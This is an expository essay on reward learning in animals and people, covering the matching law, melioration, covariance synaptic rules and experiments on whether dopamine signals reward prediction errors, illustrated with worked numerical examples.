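Some natural food sources work like a baited lever. An animal that has just emptied a patch gains by going elsewhere while the patch refills. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* that experimenters use baiting because they think it mimics this depletion and replenishment. If most of an animal's food comes from sources like these, matching is a good habit, and the animal doesn't have to remember long sequences to do it.

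An animal that matches earns less than it could when only one of the sources accumulates food. Suppose the feeder loads the left lever with probability 0.1 on each trial and keeps the pellet there until the rat presses, while the right lever delivers a pellet on 20 per cent of presses. A matching rat presses left on 44 per cent of trials, because at that rate the left lever also delivers a pellet on 20 per cent of presses. It earns 0.2 pellets a trial, the same as if it pressed only the right lever. If it pressed left on only 14 per cent of trials, nearly half of those presses would deliver a pellet, and it would earn 0.23 pellets a trial.

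### Pigeons and people who earn less by matching

Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), reports an experiment he ran with Gene Heyman in which pigeons chose between two sources of food. A timer at each source determined when food became available. The first source's timer ran only while the pigeon was working there, and the second's ran all the time, so a bird could earn the most by staying at the first source and occasionally visiting the second to collect the food that had become due. Two pigeons happened to start a new condition close to this pattern, spending a quarter or less of their time at the second source. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they shifted towards that source until their choices followed the matching law, which by Herrnstein's account reduced the food they earned by more than a third. Across the whole experiment, the birds earned less than they would have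 by choosing at random.

Unlike the unlucky rat of the earlier sections, which settled for too little because it had hardly tried the better lever, these pigeons abandoned the best pattern after their choices had been close to it. Herrnstein cites similar behaviour in the wild, from Alasdair Houston's work on the pied wagtail, a small bird found around Oxford whose food supply resembles this schedule. The wagtails spend too much time at the source that needs only an occasional visit. So the argument that matching suits natural environments holds for only some of them.

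Herrnstein's explanation was *melioration*, in which an animal shifts its behaviour towards whichever option currently gives the higher average return. The shifting stops when the returns are equal or when one option has displaced the rest, and both endpoints satisfy the matching law. He illustrated this with a tennis player who can lob the ball over an opponent at the net or hit a passing shot beside them. A lob wins the point 90 per cent of the time when it comes as a surprise and 10 per cent when the opponent fully expects it. For a passing shot the figures are 40 and 30 per cent. Nearly everyone Herrnstein asked said they would use whichever shot was working better until it stopped doing so, then switch. That leads to about two lobs in every three shots, and both shots then win 37 per cent of the time. But a player who lobbed on about 40 per cent of shots would win 44 per cent overall.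 To keep to that mix, the player would have to resist lobbing more often, even though lobs would be much more effective than passing shots.

*Melioration, matching, and maximization* (Vaughan, 1981) tested melioration against maximising, using a procedure in which a pigeon's choices in one period determined the payoffs in the next. In the first condition, both theories predicted that pigeons would spend between 12.5 and 25 per cent of their time on the right-hand key, and they did. Vaughan then changed the payoffs so that melioration predicted a move to between 75 and 87.5 per cent, and the results favoured melioration. When other experimenters cut the period from four minutes to six seconds, melioration no longer fitted the results. The pigeons didn't maximise their overall food either, but seemed to choose whichever key was more likely to deliver food at that moment. Whether pigeons meliorate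 therefore depends partly on the time over which their choices affect payoffs.

People can do as badly as pigeons. In an experiment that Herrnstein ran with Drazen Prelec and William Vaughan, 17 volunteers had ten minutes to earn money by pressing two keys. Every press earned a few cents, but a wait followed before the next trial. The wait was two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew with the share of the last ten choices that had gone to key 1. Ignoring the time taken to press, someone who always pressed key 2 would wait four seconds each time and complete about 150 trials, while someone who always pressed key 1 would wait six seconds and complete about 100. The volunteers knew they would earn more by completing more trials, and had 100 practice trials, yet all but one pressed key 1 most of the time. Some did several sessions without any systematic change in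 their choices.

This may have been an unusually hard version of the problem. Herrnstein and colleagues (1993) found that people failed to maximise more often when the reward varied in speed rather than in amount, and when past choices affected present pay over a longer run of choices. Telling people how to maximise their earnings helped only partly. In four experiments reported in *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (2002), Richard Tunney and David Shanks found that people did maximise when the size of each payment varied, but melioration persisted when payments came only with some probability. Neth, Sims and Gray found that even frequent feedback on what people could expect to earn and what the best strategy would earn did not reliably eliminate it.

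These differences are hard to explain by saying that people don't care about the total, because they do earn the higher total when the payoffs make the effect of their past choices easy to see. *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) accordingly re-examines experiments that others had taken as evidence of irrationality or impulsiveness.

### Half of the gradient

Sakai and Fukai's proof shows why a learner that misses the effect of its past choices ends up matching. Suppose there are two options, and the learner chooses option 1 with probability p on every trial, whatever it did before. If R₁ and R₂ are the average returns from the two options, the learner earns

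⟨r⟩ = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂

a trial. When past choices affect present payoffs, R₁ and R₂ themselves depend on p. The slope of average reward is then

d⟨r⟩/dp = (R₁ − R₂) + [p · dR₁/dp + (1 − p) · dR₂/dp]

R₁ − R₂ is the *direct effect* of choosing option 1 more often, which gives the learner option 1's return on a few more trials and option 2's on a few fewer. The part in square brackets is the *indirect effect*, the change in each option's return caused by the change in the learner's habits. The two effects must cancel at the maximum, unless the maximum lies at one of the ends, where the learner uses only one option.

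A learner that ignores the indirect effect stops changing when the direct effect is zero. This happens when R₁ = R₂, which is the matching law.

The argument holds for any number of options. Since the choice probabilities must add up to one, the learner can choose one option more often only by choosing others less. The direct effect of every such shift is zero only if all the options still in use have the same return. The proof assumes that the learner can make small adjustments to its choice probabilities in any direction, but it doesn't matter how the learner makes them. Any learning rule that reaches the point where the direct effect is zero produces matching.

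Sakai and Fukai illustrate the cost with a task in which the chance of reward depends on the current choice and the one before it:

| | Choose 1 now | Choose 2 now |
|---|---|---|
| Chose 1 last time | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chose 2 last time | 1 | 0.4 |

Option 1 always pays if the learner chose option 2 last time, and otherwise pays nothing. If the learner chooses option 1 with probability p on each trial, the average returns from the two options are R₁ = 1 − p and R₂ = 0.4 − 0.2p, so the average reward per trial is ⟨r⟩ = 0.4 + 0.4p − 0.8p².

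Suppose the learner starts by choosing each option half the time and earns 0.40 a trial. Option 1 returns 0.5 and option 2 returns 0.3, so the direct effect is +0.2 and the learner shifts towards option 1. But every choice of option 1 lowers the payoffs on the next trial, and this indirect effect is −0.6, so the true slope is −0.4. The learner keeps shifting towards option 1, and earning less, until it chooses option 1 on 75% of trials (p = 0.75), where both options return 0.25. It now earns 0.25 a trial, less than it earned at the start and less than it would earn by always choosing option 2.

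The best value of p is 0.25, at which the learner earns 0.45 on average. Option 1 then returns 0.75 and option 2 only 0.35, so a meliorating learner would choose option 1 more often until the two returns were equal. Strict alternation earns rewards of 1 and 0.2 in turn, and its average of 0.6 is higher than any value of p can achieve.

So the matching learner doesn't optimise in two of the four senses. It doesn't earn the maximum reward, and between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75 it doesn't follow the reward gradient, since its average step lowers its reward. Yet the same sort of rule does follow the gradient when payoffs are fixed.

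In simulations of this task, melioration, an actor-critic and a simpler policy learner all settled at matching, but stateless Q-learning did not. Matching here means choosing one option 75 per cent of the time, with both options returning the same reward per choice. A Q-learner would then store equal values for the two options and choose each half the time, so it cannot settle at 75 per cent. This is relevant to the dispute over whether brains choose by comparing stored values, because an animal that matches closely behaves more like a policy learner than a simple value learner, though a more elaborate value learner might match too.

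### The same result in a synapse

Two years earlier, Loewenstein and Seung (2006) had proved in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* that matching is the general outcome when synapses change in proportion to the *covariance* between reward and neural activity. Covariance measures whether reward tends to be above its average when activity is above its own average.

A single neuron is enough to show why. Let its activity N be 1 when the animal chooses option 1 and 0 otherwise. Then

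Cov(R, N) = pR₁ − p⟨r⟩ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

If the animal uses both options, the covariance is zero only when their returns are equal, so on average the synapse stops changing exactly when the animal's choices match reward.

The three-factor rule from the previous section is a covariance rule because it multiplies reward minus its average by activity minus its average. It followed the true slope there because the payoffs were fixed and there was no indirect effect. In Sakai and Fukai's task, the same rule follows only the direct effect.

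Crediting earlier activity as well corrects the problem. Loewenstein and Seung show that synapses maximise reward if they are driven by the sum of the covariances between the present reward and all past activity. In Sakai and Fukai's task, only one earlier trial matters. The covariance of reward with the previous trial's activity is p(1 − p)(−0.2 − 0.8p), where −0.2 − 0.8p is the indirect effect. A synapse that added the two covariances would settle at p = 0.25, which is the best value for a learner that ignores its last choice. The policy gradient theorem uses the whole later return for the same reason.

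The chemical trace at such a synapse has to last as long as a choice goes on affecting payoffs. If a pigeon's choices determine the payoffs several minutes later, the trace would have to span hundreds of pecks. Each peck would then get credit or blame for every reward that followed, and most of this would be coincidence, which would add noise. A brain with short traces would therefore do well when choices have quick effects and fall back on matching when the effects are slow. This would fit the finding that people fail more often when their choices affect payoffs over longer sequences, although nobody measured synapses in those experiments.

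### What a better memory changes

Even with the summed covariances, the learner earns only 0.45 because it ignores its previous choice and so can't alternate. Sakai and Fukai's other result is about a learner that can alternate.

If the state records the previous choice, the learner has separate choice probabilities for each row of the table. After option 1, repeating it yields 0 and switching yields 0.2, so the learner comes to choose option 2. After option 2, switching yields 1 and repeating it yields 0.4, so the learner comes to choose option 1. The learner's habits don't change these payoffs, so ignoring the effect of habits no longer does any harm. The learner alternates and earns an average of 0.6 per choice.

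A choice generally also determines the next state, and some states lead to more reward than others. Sakai and Fukai handle this with an actor-critic. They prove that if the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, the learning rule that otherwise produces matching settles at the same points as a rule that maximises reward. It then earns the maximum reward unless it gets stuck at a local maximum.

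They tested this on a harder task, in which the payoff depended on the current choice and the previous two. Choosing at random earns 0.64, and the best pattern (1, 1, 2, 2, repeated) earns 0.9. An actor-critic whose state included both previous choices reached 0.9. Versions whose state included only the last choice, or neither, earned less than the best possible with such limited memory.

On this account, an animal that loses reward by matching is still pursuing reward. Its learning rule would maximise reward, but its state leaves out information it needs. For the pigeons with the two timers, the missing information might be how long ago they last visited the source that never stops. Sakai and Fukai suggest that matching is so common because a brain can't know in advance which of the endless combinations of past sights, choices and rewards matter. They leave open how a brain searches for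 the right combination. Experimenters could test the account, which predicts that an animal that found the right state should stop matching and start to earn more, with no change in its learning rule.

### Matching in fruit flies

Behaviour alone can't show that synapses use a covariance rule, because melioration also produces matching. Rajagopalan and colleagues looked for the rule in fruit flies, whose learning circuits biologists know in unusual detail. A single fly walked in a Y-shaped arena with a different odour in each of two arms. When it reached the end of an arm that held a reward, a flash of red light activated its sugar-sensing neurons, so it tasted sugar without filling up. The researchers baited both odours and changed the odds of reward between three blocks of 80 trials.

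Across 54 blocks from 18 flies, the ratio of choices followed the ratio of rewards closely, though it was a little less extreme. Rewards from many trials back still influenced the flies' choices, so they weren't just repeating whichever choice was last rewarded. In the best fit of a model that weighted recent rewards more heavily, a reward's influence faded over about seven trials.

The learning takes place in the mushroom body, where cells that respond to odours connect to output cells that affect whether the fly accepts or rejects an odour. Dopamine released there changes these connections. When the change depends on the odour cell's activity multiplied by the dopamine signal, the rule is a covariance rule only if the average of one of the two is subtracted. Rajagopalan and colleagues fitted the possible rules to each fly's choices. Rules with such a subtraction fitted better on average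 than a rule without one, and the pattern of the fits suggested that the subtraction happens in the dopamine signal.

They then tried to break the rule by using light to activate the dopamine cells themselves instead of the sugar-sensing neurons. Every reward now produced the same dopamine signal, however much the fly expected it, and the model predicted that matching would largely disappear. It predicted that preference for the better odour would level off at around 75 per cent when one odour was always baited and the other never, and that there would be no preference when the baiting odds were 80 and 20 per cent. The flies behaved much as predicted. Eight flies showed a reliable preference in the first task, and eight in the second did not. In another 26 flies that did the three-block task, choices responded far less to changes in reward than they had with sugar.

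In a different arena, with light of similar strength, the two methods produced similar learning, which suggests the light didn't work less well on dopamine cells deep in the brain. A more serious concern is that the researchers inferred the subtraction from the flies' choices and didn't record the dopamine cells during the task. They also reached their rule by eliminating a few simple candidates, and they accept that more complicated rules might fit as well.

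Because both odours were baited, matching was also close to the best the flies could do. The experiment is good evidence about the learning rule, but it doesn't show flies giving up reward to match. Removing the baiting would test the rule further, because a fly with a covariance rule should then choose the better odour every time. Mice in unbaited tasks commonly match probabilities instead, which a pure covariance rule doesn't predict. Rajagopalan and colleagues therefore don't assume that all species match by the same mechanism.

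### Why animals undermatch

The flies' choices were slightly closer to even than their rewards were. This is *undermatching*, and researchers find it in many species. Loewenstein describes it with a single number, k. If an option supplies a share r of the reward and gets a share p of the choices, then

p − 0.5 = k(r − 0.5)

Exact matching means k = 1. With k = 0.8, an option that supplies 80 per cent of the reward gets only 74 per cent of the choices.

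Herrnstein had already seen a severe failure of credit assignment in 1961. The close match between pecks and food in his pigeon data depended on a 1.5-second penalty after each switch between keys, during which no peck could bring food. Without the penalty, two birds that got about 66 per cent of their food from one key gave it only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks. Herrnstein thought that food sometimes arrived straight after a switch and so rewarded the switching itself, which pushes choices towards an even split.

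Loewenstein looked for a cause in the synapse. A covariance rule has to subtract an average, which a real synapse is unlikely to do exactly. If the rule removes only 90 per cent of the average reward, and none of the average activity, then besides the covariance each synapse receives a constant push equal to a tenth of average reward times average activity. This push would strengthen the synapses without limit, but they saturate. Together, the push and the saturation draw both synapses towards the same strength, at which the animal would choose each option equally often. The covariance still draws them towards matching, so the animal settles between equal choice and matching, and close to matching if the error is small.

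The effect on behaviour is small even though the synapses change a great deal, because choice in Loewenstein's model depends on the ratio of the two synaptic strengths, not their size. Subtracting too much also causes undermatching. However, the faulty rule compensates less than an exact covariance rule does when the decision circuit happens to favour one side.

The fly data partly fit this account. A rule without any subtraction fitted some flies' choices better, and those flies tended to undermatch more. But Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that the flies might undermatch because they average reward over too long a period and so carry old odds into a new block. A brain that saves effort by keeping its policy simple would also undermatch. Loewenstein says that undermatching is consistent with an approximate covariance rule but doesn't prove it, and proposes making reward depend directly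 on neural activity to distinguish the rule from the alternatives.

An animal may have little reason to correct the error. The rat with the two baited levers loses less than 1 per cent of its pellets by pressing left on 80 per cent of trials instead of 86. In Sakai and Fukai's task, undermatching even increases reward, from 0.25 to 0.29 for a learner that slips from 75 to 70 per cent.

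## Does dopamine carry the teaching signal that the theory requires?

The fruit flies' choices suggested that their dopamine signal carries reward minus expected reward, but nobody recorded the dopamine cells while the flies were choosing. Researchers have recorded dopamine cells in monkeys and rodents for decades, and most have interpreted the cells' activity as the reward prediction error, δ.

A value learner needs δ as its teaching signal, and a policy learner needs reward minus a baseline. Either signal must rise when things go better than expected and fall when they go worse, in proportion to the surprise. Most of the evidence is about the direction of the change, and much less is about whether its size is proportional to the surprise.

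### Bursts and dips

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys with the equations of temporal-difference learning. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes what they found. In addition to the shift already described, from firing at the juice to firing at the cue before it, dopamine cells fired below their resting rate when a light that had come to predict juice came on and no juice followed.

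The equation for δ predicts both the shift and the dip. The dip corresponds to the error of −1 when the rat's feeder jammed after the click. It is more informative than the shift because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. A pleasure signal should not fall below its resting level, and a general surprise signal should rise.

But anyone who fits this equation to recordings has to choose how rewarding the juice is, how fast the monkey learns and what counts as a state. These choices leave so much freedom that a good fit is only weak evidence for the theory. Even a bad fit may not count against it, because the modeller may have chosen badly.

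### A test that doesn't assume what the animal likes

The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found a way round this in 2008. They asked what must be true of any prediction-error signal, whatever the animal finds rewarding and however it forms its expectations. They imagined an animal that receives prizes from lotteries with known odds, and derived three conditions:

1. If one prize produces more activity than another when both come from the same lottery, it must do so in every lottery that contains both.
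2. If a prize produces more activity when it comes from one lottery than from another, then so must every other prize that both lotteries contain.
3. Prizes that the animal fully expects must all produce the same activity.

In the first section's example, one lever delivers a pellet on 40 per cent of presses and the other on 80 per cent. A pellet gives an error of 0.6 from the 40 per cent lever and 0.2 from the 80 per cent lever. An empty feeder gives −0.4 and −0.8 respectively. The error is higher for the 40 per cent lever in both cases, as the second condition requires. A signal that measured only how surprising an outcome was would not meet this condition, because a pellet is more surprising from the 40 per cent lever but an empty feeder is more surprising from the 80 per cent lever.

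In 2010, Robb Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Paul Glimcher tested the conditions on brain scans of people winning and losing money in lotteries. Activity in the striatum, a large region deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine, met all three, as did activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no prediction-error model can explain it. It looked more like a response to how striking an outcome was. The scans measured blood oxygen, not dopamine, but in 2014 Andrew Hart, Rutledge, Glimcher and Paul Phillips measured dopamine itself in rats. They recorded it in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most often studied in this debate, and found that it also met the conditions.

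The conditions say only which of two responses must be larger, not by how much, and a learner can go wrong on a signal that passes. Suppose one lever always gives one pellet and another gives three pellets on 30 per cent of presses, so that it averages 0.9. A rat's dopamine signal registers good surprises at double strength and bad ones at normal strength. Its estimate for the second lever stops changing when the upward and downward pushes cancel:

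0.3 × 2 × (3 − V) = 0.7 × V

This gives V ≈ 1.38, so the rat prefers the gamble to the certain pellet and loses a tenth of its food. Its signal still meets all three conditions. Hart and colleagues also reported that dopamine in their rats rose and fell symmetrically with good and bad surprises. I think this symmetry is at least as important as passing the test for judging whether learning increases reward.

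### Adding and removing dopamine

Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does, using an effect called *blocking*. Rats first learn that a tone predicts sugar water. A second cue is then presented with the tone, followed by the same sugar water. The rats learn little about the second cue, because the tone already predicts the sugar and there is no error to learn from. But when Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics, which here meant activating the rats' dopamine cells with laser light, as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. Activating the cells when expected sugar didn't arrive also slowed the rats' unlearning.

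That result concerns errors at the time of reward. Temporal-difference learning also requires an error when a cue raises the value expected, before any reward arrives. Etienne Maes and colleagues tested this in 2020. Their rats learned that food followed cue A, and then received a new cue, C, followed by A but no food. Rats normally come to respond to C too. The theory attributes this to an error of γV(A) − V(C) when A arrives, which is 0.9 if A is worth 1, C is worth nothing yet and γ is 0.9. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine at the start of A, the rats did not learn about C.

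A blocking experiment favours the view that the dopamine burst at cue A was a prediction error rather than the prediction of food itself. If the burst had been the prediction, suppressing it should have removed that prediction and let the rats learn about an added cue, but blocking persisted.

Other evidence complicates the idea that dopamine adds value to cues. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine cells while rats learned relationships between events, with and without reward. The rats associated the cues that preceded the activation with whatever came next, even a worthless cue, but the cues themselves did not acquire value. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) had already reviewed evidence in *The Dopamine Prediction Error* that prediction errors drive learning well beyond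 the transfer of value to a cue. An animal that learns which event follows which is building a model of the world. Dopamine that supports this learning would help the animal choose by expected reward, but would not by itself make rewarded actions more likely.

*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* notes that much of this work has used simple conditioning or bandit tasks, in which the experimenter sets the odds and sizes of reward. When a cue brings food whatever the animal does, an experiment can show that the animal learns to predict reward, but not that it learns to get more of it.

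### What the rival accounts would permit

Several groups now propose that dopamine signals something other than the teaching signal the theory requires. Their proposals make different predictions and allow different kinds of optimising.

| What dopamine signals | A prediction that sets the account apart | Sense of "optimises" it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | The response to randomly timed rewards shrinks as the animal comes to expect them | Following the reward gradient, if the signal has the right proportions |
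| That an event matters enough to look back for its cause | The response to randomly timed rewards grows with experience | Choosing by expected reward, if another system turns the learned causes into choices |
| How large a learning step to take | Extra dopamine can weaken the behaviour that came before it | Following the reward gradient, if another signal supplies the direction |
| Novelty or salience | Shocks raise dopamine as well as rewards | None by itself, since it doesn't distinguish good from bad |

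None of these accounts requires the animal to seek dopamine. The evidence on whether animals do seek it comes from self-stimulation experiments.

### Learning backwards from reward

The second account is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"), a model that Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). A prediction-error learner estimates how often reward follows a cue. In ANCCR, the animal instead waits until something important happens, then looks back to check whether the cue came before it more often than expected by chance. Dopamine marks the events that warrant this search.

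Looking back is economical, because rewards are rarer than possible cues, but an animal also needs forecasts. ANCCR gets them from Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose 40 of 100 trials contain an odour, 30 of those 40 bring water, and no other trials do. Every reward followed the odour, so the retrospective probability, P(cue | reward), is 1. The forecast, P(reward | cue), is therefore 1 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which matches the 30 in 40 odour trials that bring water.

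Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in which the two theories made different predictions, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. Under the prediction-error account, the dopamine response should start high and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth was not due to their gradually discovering that they liked sugar. The response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas a standard model predicts a larger error when the sugar comes early.

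In another test, mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone began, and the experimenters then permanently increased the delay to nine seconds. If delayed rewards are discounted, the tone should have lost value. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. When sugar no longer followed the tone, dopamine still rose at the tone well after the mice had stopped licking.

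These results are hard to reconcile with the versions of temporal-difference learning that Jeong and colleagues tested, but they don't rule out every version. The neuroscientist Joe Paton told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though it had not yet published the work. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the ANCCR research, replied that no single version explains all the known results. Both points seem fair. The failure of one set of states doesn't refute the theory, but the theory is hard to refute if researchers can assume a new set of states for each experiment.

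### Does it matter what announces the other rewards?

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) answered with an experiment designed to distinguish between the two theories. Mice learned that water followed odour A on 75 per cent of its trials. In each session, 40 per cent of trials had odour A, 20 per cent had an odour that was never followed by water, and 40 per cent were blank. In the next phase, one group also got water on 75 per cent of the blank trials, without warning. Another group got the same extra water, but it was signalled by a third odour.

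Half of all rewards now followed odour A in both groups, so a measure that works only backward from reward to A gives the same value for both. So does a common forward measure, the chance of water with A minus the chance without it. But mice that got unannounced water licked less at odour A, while mice that got announced water licked about as much as before. Dopamine at odour A fell sharply in the first group and much less in the second.

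Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. The error at odour A is the discounted value of A minus the value of the moment before it. When water may arrive at any time without warning, waiting becomes more valuable, so the error at odour A shrinks. The prediction depends on how the model represents the time between trials. A model that left it out predicted no change in either group, and one that tracked it perfectly predicted a fall in both. Qian and colleagues reproduced the observed pattern with a different representation, and artificial networks that they trained by temporal-difference learning developed a similar one without being given it.

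Whether Sakai and Fukai's learner matched or maximised also depended on the states it used. A brain could carry an accurate prediction error and still miss most of the reward if it computed that error over the wrong states. The networks show that learning can produce suitable states, so the modeller need not supply them after seeing the data.

Experiments with free rewards have produced conflicting evidence. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, each of two cues was followed by a different food, and one of the foods also came without a cue. The animals' approach weakened only for the cue whose food also came free. A model based on causal relationships matched the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement-learning model.

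The newest evidence that animals learn by looking back from rewards to cues is a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). When a cue stops bringing reward, animals stop responding, but they relearn quickly if the reward returns, so some memory must survive. ANCCR's explanation is that the animal stores how often the cue preceded past rewards and can't update this while no rewards arrive. On this account, only rewards that come without the cue should erase the memory.

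Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar. Another heard unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded B trials. Both groups stopped licking at A. When sugar followed A again, the first group relearned within a few trials, but the second needed about as long as it had the first time, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned. Suppressing dopamine when the sugar arrived on B trials preserved the memory of A.

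A rival explanation is that animals infer hidden contexts and store the old memory under one of them. To test this, the researchers gave another group the same five days of A without sugar as the first group, followed by several days of rewarded B trials. If the mice had already stored the memory under a separate context, the later sugar should not have affected it, but these mice were still slow to relearn A.

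Rewards announced by another cue erased the memory of tone A in the preprint but barely reduced licking at odour A in Qian and colleagues' experiment. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in an important way, because water still followed odour A but not tone A. The mice in the preprint also took longer to stop licking at tone A when tone B was still rewarded, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to the mice generalising from one tone to the other. Similar generalising between odours might have protected the response to odour A. An experiment that varied how similar the cues were could test this.

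### The time between rewards

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, found that mice learn in fewer trials when rewards are further apart. They taught mice that sugar followed a quarter-second tone. Mice began to lick at the tone after an average of 94 trials when trials were about a minute apart, but after only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups therefore learned after roughly an hour and a half of training, and the first group's 85 extra trials did not make it learn sooner.

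With waits of 30 and 300 seconds between trials, mice needed 176 and 16.7 trials to learn. The dopamine response to the tone appeared earlier than licking did, but followed the same rule. The rule also held for learning about shocks, so it isn't specific to reward. When trials were an hour apart, though, the rule failed, and mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

ANCCR leads to this rule because it multiplies two quantities that must cover the same stretch of the past. It updates its estimate of how often the cue comes before a reward only when a reward arrives, but it continuously updates its estimate of how common rewards and cues are. If the continuous estimate replaces 1 per cent of its contents each minute and rewards arrive every ten minutes, the other estimate must replace about 10 per cent at each reward.

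How quickly mice learn depends on the time between rewards, not the time between cues. Burke and colleagues showed this by leaving out the sugar on half the trials, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. The mice then learned after 45 rewards, half the usual number. Limiting mice to six trials a day did not speed up learning when the trials were still a minute apart, so fullness and overnight sleep are unlikely explanations for the faster learning.

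A standard temporal-difference model with states for the waiting time did not reproduce the rule. When the researchers made its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, it came much closer to the mice's behaviour, though not as close as ANCCR. They object that nothing in the theory justifies this adjustment. The objection is reasonable if the theory is meant to explain learning speed. It is weaker against the claim that animals follow the reward gradient, because the rule describes the size of the learning steps, and steps of many sizes can go in the right direction.

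Another of their findings bears more directly on the error signal. In the mice that got sugar on half the trials, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip when sugar was missing appeared only after about 107. The usual theory predicts that the two should develop together, since an animal that has learned to expect sugar should register its absence. In between, these mice showed the dopamine burst seen in the classic recordings but not the dip, and a learner that relied on such a signal would have overestimated future reward.

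### Dopamine as the size of the step

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* completely separates size from direction. The nine mice whose behaviour favoured a REINFORCE-type model were thirsty and had their heads held still. One second after a half-second tone ended, a drop of sweetened water appeared at a spout. About one drop in ten came without a tone. The mice had no prior training, so the researchers could observe the whole learning process. Many earlier studies had used animals that already knew the task.

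The mice received water whatever they did, so they could improve only by collecting it sooner. Over 800 trials, they reacted faster to the water's arrival and began to lick before it came. The researchers fitted two simple models with equal numbers of parameters, a policy learner and a value learner, to this early licking. The policy learner fit the data better by 252.6 ± 70.8 units of log likelihood, a large margin. But the models differed in more than their learning rules, because the policy learner learned from how quickly the mouse collected its water, while the value learner learned from the water itself. Part of the policy learner's advantage may come from using a better measure of what the mice were improving.

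Coddington and colleagues then built a larger model, in which a small artificial network controls simulated licking. The model scores each trial as e^(−t/500), where t is the delay in milliseconds before the mouse collects the water. Immediate collection scores 1, and a delay of half a second scores 0.37. The score has the same form as an exponentially discounted reward of 1, so a model that improves its score is also climbing a reward gradient, provided that reward means promptly collected water. The difference between the actual and expected scores determines the direction of learning, and dopamine only multiplies the size of the step.

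Differences between the mice gave an early clue in favour of this. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were the slowest to collect it at the end (r = 0.81), and they prepared for it least. If a larger dopamine response meant a larger positive error, we would expect those mice to have learned more.

The main test used a laser to add dopamine when the water arrived. A weak pulse of 150 milliseconds roughly doubled the mouse's natural dopamine response. Five mice received the pulse only on trials when they had licked in anticipation, and six others only on trials when they had not.

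The theories make different predictions for a mouse that has licked early. It is already doing nearly as well as it can, so chance more often makes the trial slightly worse than expected. Suppose the average error is −0.2. If dopamine sets the size of the learning step, doubling the step turns −0.2 into −0.4, and the mouse learns to lick less. But if dopamine is the error itself, adding 0.5 turns −0.2 into +0.3, and the mouse learns to lick more. On trials without early licking, the average error is positive because the mouse can hardly do worse than it expects, so doubling the step should increase licking.

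The mice behaved as the step-size account predicted. Early licking decreased in the group that received extra dopamine on trials with early licking, and increased in the group that received it on the other trials. The dopamine response to the tone changed in the same direction as the licking. The researchers also simulated four alternatives, in which dopamine carried the policy learner's error, the error of either of two kinds of value learner, or reinforced whatever the mouse had just done. Each alternative made a wrong prediction for at least one of the two groups.

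A larger learning step would not explain why rats learned about a blocked cue, because the error in that experiment should have been close to zero, leaving almost nothing for the step to multiply. Coddington and colleagues suggest that the strength of the stimulation explains the learning. When they gave four other mice half-second pulses at higher power, on trials with early licking, the result reversed and the mice licked more. In a separate experiment, they paired a flash of light with the laser that followed it, and gave no water. After five days, strong pulses had produced a dopamine response to the flash, but weak ones had not. Strong pulses raised dopamine about five times as much as a natural reward did, yet their settings are common in the field. Some of the causal evidence for a prediction error may therefore show the effects of dopamine at levels far above normal.

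The groups were small, and the mice were tested on one task, in which they could not control whether they got water. The account also requires a signed error, and the experiments did not identify the cells that carry it. Separating the size of a step from its direction also does not guarantee that the mice follow the gradient. If steps tend to be larger after good surprises than after bad ones, the average step is skewed in the same way as for the rat that preferred the gamble. The laser experiment demonstrated this, because larger steps on the wrong trials taught mice to prepare less for their water. In simulations, though, the natural pattern of step sizes led to better final performance than constant steps did.

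Burke and colleagues point out that in their own model, the step-size model and a model in which dopamine signals salience, dopamine affects how much an animal learns. If that is right, the recordings are weaker evidence than they seemed of what the animal is learning to get.

### Which quantity could the signal teach?

If dopamine does carry prediction errors, it may carry many different ones. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine cells in mice differ in how much reward counts as better than expected. Some increase their firing only for large rewards, and others do so even for small ones. The researchers explained this by proposing that cells vary in how heavily they weight good surprises relative to bad ones.

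In the gambling rat example, cells that double good surprises would learn a value of 1.38 pellets for the three-pellet lever, and cells that double bad surprises would learn 0.53. The true average is 0.9. Together, the cells hold information about the whole range of outcomes, not just the average. A brain could combine their estimates to maximise expected reward, or rely mostly on the low ones to avoid risk. The recordings are consistent with either, so we can't tell from them which objective the animal has.

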